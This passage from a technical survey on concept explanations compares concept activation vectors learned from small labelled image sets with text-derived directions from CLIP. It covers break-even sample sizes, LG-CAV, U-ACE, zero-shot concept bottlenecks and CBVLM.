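The first five methods don't fit anything for an individual concept, so they are strictly similarity-based. VCR is a borderline case because its separate regressions reduce to a shared map. The last three adjust the concepts themselves to the data, so they have to be refitted when a concept is added. Like VCR, the closely related LG-CAV learns CAVs from CLIP's scores, but it also uses some labelled concept images.

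## With few labelled examples, do learned or similarity-based methods do better?

Averaging the activations of ten striped photographs gives a noisy concept activation vector (CAV). A direction derived from the word "striped" has no sampling noise, but it may be consistently wrong. More photographs reduce the noise in the CAV but don't correct the word-based direction, so the better method depends on how many photographs the CAV needs to become as accurate as the word-based direction.

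### The break-even number of images

Take the made-up noise level used earlier, $50D^2$ per example, with as many reference images as concept images. The CAV variance is then $100D^2/n$, and the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 100/n}}.$$

A text direction has some fixed cosine $c$ with the true direction. The two are equally good when

$$n = \frac{100\,c^2}{1-c^2}.$$

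The learned direction overtakes a text direction of cosine 0.5 at about 33 images, and one of cosine 0.7 at about 96. These figures are only an illustration, because the noise level and both cosines are invented. With a tenth of the noise, roughly what the purpose-written stories showed in language models, the break-even points fall to 3 and 10. With unlimited reference images they halve, to 17 and 48. (A more flexible learned method doesn't avoid the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of concept activation regions also falls roughly as $1/N$ towards a small floor.)

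If a random 20% of the labels in both sets are wrong, the analyst needs 2.8 times as many images to do as well as with text, so the break-even points rise to 93 and 267.

A biased image source favours text even more. Suppose that unlimited images from the source would give a direction with cosine $b$ to the true one. The break-even point is then

$$n = \frac{100}{b^2/c^2 - 1},$$

and if $b$ is no larger than $c$, there isn't one. The earlier estimate for a single X-ray collection was $b = 0.65$. A learned direction from such a source needs about 145 images to overtake a text direction of cosine 0.5, and it never overtakes one of 0.7.

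An analyst can estimate whether the CAV or the text direction is more accurate for a given concept. Let $R$ be the reliability of the full CAV, estimated from split halves, and $m$ its cosine with the text direction at the same layer. The CAV's cosine with its limit, the direction it would converge to with unlimited examples from the same source, is about $\sqrt{R}$. The text direction's cosine with that limit is about $m/\sqrt{R}$, so the CAV is closer whenever $R$ is larger than $m$. With a reliability of 0.30 and a cosine of 0.25, the CAV is slightly closer, at 0.55 compared with 0.46. This check assumes that the CAV's limit is the correct direction, so it can't detect a biased source.

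The analyst can also combine the two. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) models a class name as worth a certain number of labelled images,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ describes how widely images scatter around the centre of their class and $\tau^2$ how far the name's embedding typically lies from that centre. In the illustration, $\kappa$ is the break-even number itself, 33 or 96. Counting the text direction as $\kappa$ extra images raises the cosine to $1/\sqrt{1 + 100/(n+\kappa)}$:

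| Concept images, $n$ | Images only | With text of cosine 0.5 | With text of cosine 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The combination does better than either direction alone at every sample size, though at 500 images the text adds almost nothing. The formula assumes that the two directions' errors are unrelated. If the directions from the word "bed" and from photographs of beds both partly pick up lamps, averaging them won't remove that shared error.

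### How many images is a class name worth?

In the original CLIP paper (2021), Radford and colleagues compared CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which uses only the names of the classes, with logistic regression trained on a few labelled images per class in the same embedding space. Averaged over 20 datasets, the zero-shot classifier did as well as logistic regression with four images per class. The number of images per class that logistic regression needed to match the zero-shot classifier ranged from less than one to an estimated 184, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. On ImageNet it was 16. For flower species and satellite photographs, logistic regression did better than the zero-shot classifier with just one labelled image per class.

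A concept's name can be as useful as several labelled images. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because a name specifies the concept directly, while a single photograph shows many things and doesn't settle which of them is the concept. On most datasets, however, a linear classifier trained on all the labels was 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than classification by name. Classification by name worked especially badly for detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

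A median of 5.4 is far below the 33 and 96 in the illustration. One likely reason is that whole classes of object are well separated in CLIP's embedding space, whereas an attribute such as "striped" may be a small signal in the middle layer of an ordinary classifier.

Newer image encoders reduce the value of text further. DINOv3, a vision model with no matching text encoder, has a $\kappa$ of zero. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, it was weak with one image per class but reached the best reported accuracy by eight. In the same paper, it made little difference whether the class name was used as extra weighted examples or as a starting point for the classifier, as long as its weight was chosen consistently.

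All these numbers describe classification, and the break-even point for explanation could be higher or lower. A learned classifier may be more accurate because it uses image backgrounds or cancels correlated noise, and both can turn its direction away from the concept. A text direction has to be mapped into the network under study, which adds an error that tests inside CLIP don't include.

### Adding text to a small concept set

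LG-CAV, short for language-guided CAV, is a direct attempt to rescue CAVs from small samples. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, first confirmed that CAVs trained on few images are poor, both at recognising their concept and at matching the classes related to it. They then used CLIP to supply the missing information in three steps:

1. CLIP scores a large pool of unlabelled images for the phrase, and the method keeps the highest and lowest scorers, 1,000 in total.
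2. The network under study processes the same 1,000 images.
3. The method adjusts a vector $v$ until its cosine with each image's activations matches CLIP's score for that image.

The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x}\big(\cos(v, h(x)) - \tilde s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\tilde s(x)$ is CLIP's score after a correction. The correction matters because CLIP's scores and the network's cosines are on different scales. Suppose that CLIP's scores for "skyscraper" average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while cosines between pairs of images in the network average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 0.26 is three standard deviations above average, so it becomes $0.60 + 3 \times 0.10 = 0.90$. Without this step, the targets barely differ from one another, and the fit mostly matches their average.

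The full method also averages over several phrasings and gives more weight to unlabelled images whose similarity to the labelled ones is consistent. Huang and colleagues tested it on 468 concepts from Broden in nine networks, using ten images with each concept and ten without it. The table gives the accuracy on new images for four of the networks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | ViT-B |
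|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 68.9% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 65.4% |
| Text-to-Concept | 70.0% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial TCAV | 72.6% | 73.9% | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| LG-CAV without the correction | 67.2% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| LG-CAV with the correction | 74.9% | 76.3% | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| Full LG-CAV | 77.5% | 79.1% | 70.7% | 70.5% |

The second row comes closest to a direct comparison of text with a small concept set. Text-to-Concept, which maps phrases into the network, beat the ordinary CAV by one or two points, so a phrase worked slightly better than ten labelled images on each side. Using text and images together did better still, but only after the correction. Without it, the combination did worse than the labelled images alone, so text guidance can easily make results worse.

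The ordinary CAV may have been a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues trained it with ten passes over 20 images at a small learning rate, which could leave a classifier close to its random starting point. They didn't include the difference of means, which doesn't have this problem and usually works better with few examples.

More unlabelled images improved LG-CAV only up to a point, as would happen if the text contributed a fixed error. Replacing CLIP with EVA-CLIP, a better vision-language model, raised the accuracy in ResNet-18 from 77.5% to 79.9%. The break-even point should therefore rise as these models improve.

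The evidence that LG-CAV gives better explanations is weaker. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the CAV and the gradient of the class score for pairs of concepts and classes with similar names. In ResNet-18, LG-CAV raised this cosine from 0.06 to 0.25 and the average TCAV score for such pairs from 0.76 to 0.96. But the network may not use a concept just because its name is similar to the class's, and text guidance could raise both measures anyway, because it tends to pull a CAV towards classes with related names. The gains were also smaller in earlier layers, where analysts often apply TCAV. At a middle layer of ResNet-18, the cosine rose only from 0.003 to 0.014.

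Huang and colleagues also trained LG-CAVs for 40 ImageNet classes without labelled concept images. The 100 images that each CAV ranked highest included, on average, 73% to 86% of the 50 that CLIP ranked highest, depending on the network, compared with 5% for a random vector. Since CLIP supplied both the training scores and the rankings used for evaluation, this shows that the transfer works, but not that CLIP's rankings matched the concepts. Their experiments on the other datasets, ImageNet, CUB-200-2011 and CIFAR-100, used LG-CAVs to improve the networks. On the whole of ImageNet, retraining the last layer using LG-CAVs raised accuracy by at most 0.68 percentage points.

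### Allowing for noise in text scores

U-ACE, or Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations, uses no labelled concept images and tries to discount phrases that it can't measure well. It comes from Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. For each phrase, U-ACE looks for the direction in the network's last layer that best reproduces CLIP's scores across the probe dataset. Let $\cos\alpha$ be the cosine between the two lists of scores, and $\cos\theta$ the CLIP similarity between one image and the phrase. The concept's strength in that image and its margin of error are

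$$m = \cos\theta\,\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\,\sin\alpha.$$

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.26 with both "foliage" and "elevator". The network's activations reproduce the foliage scores well, with $\cos\alpha = 0.9$, and the elevator scores badly, with $\cos\alpha = 0.3$. Foliage then has strength 0.23 and error 0.42, while elevator has strength 0.08 and error 0.92.

A regression then predicts the network's class score $y(x)$ from all the strengths together. It chooses the weights $w_k$ that minimise

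$$\sum_x \Big(y(x) - \sum_k w_k\, m_k(x)\Big)^2 + \rho \sum_k \epsilon_k^2\, w_k^2,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the average error of concept $k$ and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the errors above are typical, the penalty on the weight for elevator is 4.8 times as strong as the penalty for foliage. U-ACE ranks the concepts by each weight divided by its own standard deviation.

Piratla and colleagues compared U-ACE with TCAV and two simpler text-based methods. One builds CAVs from phrases and fits a classifier to the resulting concept scores, and the other predicts the network's output directly from CLIP's scores. The reference ranking came from a regression of the network's output on human labels for every concept. The table shows how far each method's ranks differed from the reference ranks, averaged over the top 20 reference concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random ranking would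 differ by about 0.49 for scenes and 0.42 for birds.

| Test | TCAV | CAVs from phrases | CLIP scores | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, ADE20k | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Scenes, Pascal | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Bird attributes | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The two scene rows fit the break-even idea. TCAV beat both simple text methods with ADE20k labels but did little better than chance with Pascal labels, where only 215 of the roughly 720 concepts had at least two labelled examples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of labels may not fully explain the result.

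U-ACE beat TCAV on both scene datasets, but part of its lead over the other text methods came from their default settings. With a stronger penalty, the method that builds CAVs from phrases reached 0.12 and 0.11, almost the same as U-ACE. That method's rankings then differed by 0.46 between ADE20k and Pascal, compared with 0.19 for U-ACE. U-ACE's clearest advantage is therefore that its rankings depend less on the probe dataset.

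For birds, TCAV, which uses human labels, did better than the text methods. Its top ten attributes included an average of 1.7 of the yardstick's top ten, compared with 1.3 for U-ACE. Two random lists of ten from 112 attributes would share 0.9 on average, so the text methods were barely better than chance, and TCAV wasn't good either. Fine details such as the colour of a wing bar are hard for CLIP. U-ACE's margin of error doesn't cover that weakness, because it measures whether the network can reproduce CLIP's scores, not whether the scores are right. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

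CLIP can also give a high score to a concept that isn't in the picture, like the hammock on the empty beach. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared average scores for images with and without a concept, and found that CLIP did not reliably distinguish concepts that were present from those only associated with the image's class. Rerunning the analysis doesn't reveal these errors, or even which concepts the network represents badly. When Piratla and colleagues refitted their text-based directions 100 times with new seeds and data splits, the spread across runs had a similarity of −0.13 with the concepts' actual error rates. U-ACE's formula did better, but its similarity was still a modest 0.36.

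These tests use a regression as the standard, so they also favour concepts that merely occur together with the class. Piratla and colleagues also ran tests where the right answer was known. In one, they trained three networks on pictures of cars and planes with a letter U or Z pasted in. The U appeared with cars always, half the time or never, depending on the network. U-ACE and the other methods all correctly gave the U less importance for cars when it appeared with them less often, so this test doesn't show which method is better. When the researchers added 50 irrelevant animal names to the list of concepts, U-ACE still ranked the relevant ones highly, while the two simple text methods got steadily worse. In another test, a small network learned to tell red and green images from blue and white ones. When the probe dataset contained no red images, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance,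 while U-ACE reported a large uncertainty.

### Recognising a concept and explaining a prediction

Much of the evidence for methods without training comes from a different task, recognising concepts in images. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck with no trained parts. For each image, the method retrieves the 2,048 most similar phrases from a bank of about five million, finds a sparse weighted sum of them that approximates the image's embedding, and compares that sum with the class names. On bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, it identified the attributes with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a bottleneck trained on the labels. A trained bottleneck that relied on CLIP instead of labels for information about the attributes reached only 45.6%.

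Their results also show where class names come close to training and where they don't. All of these use the same version of CLIP:

| Images | CLIP, names only | Zero-shot bottleneck | Linear classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 85.8% | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Scenes | 61.2% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 61.9% | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| Flowers | 63.4% | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Textures | 43.2% | 43.9% | 74.8% |
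| Satellite photographs | 35.5% | 36.1% | 93.0% |

(Their figure of 24.5% for CLIP on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, is probably a mistake. *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024) lists 86% and 93% for two other versions of CLIP, along with similarly low figures for textures.)

A zero-shot bottleneck predicts from a weighted sum of its concepts, so those concepts determine its prediction. Removing the concepts with the largest weights reduced accuracy on birds fastest, as the design implies. But the concepts explain only the bottleneck's own predictions, so they don't help an analyst who wants to know why some other classifier predicted "zebra".

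In *CBVLM*, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025) asked a vision-language model about each clinical sign in turn, with up to four labelled examples in the prompt. They then listed the detected signs and asked the model for a diagnosis. These are the balanced accuracies for detecting the signs, where guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 50%. CLAT is a trained concept-based method designed for eye disease.

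| Images | Trained bottleneck | CLAT | CBVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, Derm7pt | 75.7% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| Skin disease, SkinCon | 72.8% | 62.6% | 79.8% |
| Chest X-rays, CORDA | 76.2% | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| Eye scans, DDR | 59.1% | 76.6% | 82.7% |

CBVLM requires no training, but for each new image it picks the most similar examples from a labelled pool of 346 to 2,582 images. With a tenth of the pool, it still beat the trained bottleneck on every dataset except Derm7pt. The comparison somewhat favours CBVLM, because Patrício and colleagues report the best of twelve vision-language models for each dataset. The trained bottleneck for eye scans was also weak, with 23.6% balanced accuracy on a five-way diagnosis. Another network produced the labels for the chest X-rays, so good results there partly reflect agreement with that network.

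CBVLM's diagnosis may not depend on the list of signs, because the second prompt still contains the image. Including the list did improve the diagnoses, which suggests that it has some effect. A stronger test would replace "present" with "absent" for one sign and check whether the diagnosis changes.

A more promising use of such models is to label concept sets. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to name whatever was inside a box drawn on an image. With 20 kinds of object to choose from, the models were right 62% to 88% of the time. With 89 kinds of object part, they were right 16% to 51% of the time. On ADE20K, which has about 3,000 possible labels, the models answered freely and the researchers matched each answer to the nearest label. Accuracy for objects was 4% to 27%. The largest model did best in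 all three cases, and all four are small by current standards, so better results are probably possible now.

Labels of this quality can still be useful, because unlabelled images are plentiful. If half the images in a concept set were mislabelled at random and the reference set were clean, the difference of means would need about four times as many images to reach the same angle. Systematic confusion, such as labelling hooves as legs, would still bias the CAV.

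### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared how well explanations from learned and text-based directions match a known answer while varying both the number of concept images and the share of wrong labels. Huang and colleagues used a fixed ten labelled images per side in their main comparison. Piratla and colleagues had known answers, but only for a few small networks trained on pictures that had a pasted letter or were a single colour, and they didn't vary the labels.

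The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could train networks on images with planted features, as in the caption test of the original TCAV paper, and measure each feature's true effect by adding and removing it. They could then compute a difference-of-means direction from 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 images, with up to 40% of the labels swapped, and compare its concept sensitivities with those of a text direction and a weighted mixture of the two. Each repetition should draw new concept images. The planted features should include some that CLIP recognises badly, because otherwise the comparison would favour the text direction.

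### Which concepts suit which method

For common objects, text is the better starting point when an analyst has fewer than about ten labelled images. Class names come within a few points of a trained classifier for pets and scenes, and in Huang and colleagues' tests a phrase slightly outperformed ten images per side. But photographs of common objects are easy to find, so an analyst can usually collect enough to outperform the phrase within an afternoon. The phrase is still useful as a check, because its errors come from a different source.

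Learned directions work better for textures. CLIP identified 43% of textures by name, while a trained classifier identified 75%. Concept sets with a hundred or more striped images also already exist. Choosing among dozens of texture names is harder than recognising stripes alone, so CLIP may do better on a single obvious texture than these figures suggest. Human labels also did better for fine attributes such as a bird's markings, although neither kind of explanation agreed well with the standard used for comparison.

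Specialist medical signs are the hardest case, because labels are scarce and general models like CLIP encode little information about them. Seventy images per sign weren't enough for good CAVs in the melanoma network described earlier. CBVLM's results suggest that a vision-language model with access to a few hundred labelled examples can detect many signs reasonably well. Such a model could label a larger concept set for a CAV, with a specialist checking a sample, though nobody has tested whether the resulting explanations are correct. Rare signs would remain a problem. One category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in only four of the chest X-rays, and none of the twelve models detected it.

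There is hardly any evidence from images for abstract traits such as honesty or menace. CLIP handles counting and negation poorly, so it isn't safe to assume that a phrase captures anything less visible than an object. In language models, truthfulness was among the slowest concepts to converge, so a handful of examples isn't enough there either. But an analyst studying a language model can generate hundreds of stories, whereas there is no comparable supply of trustworthy pictures for honesty.
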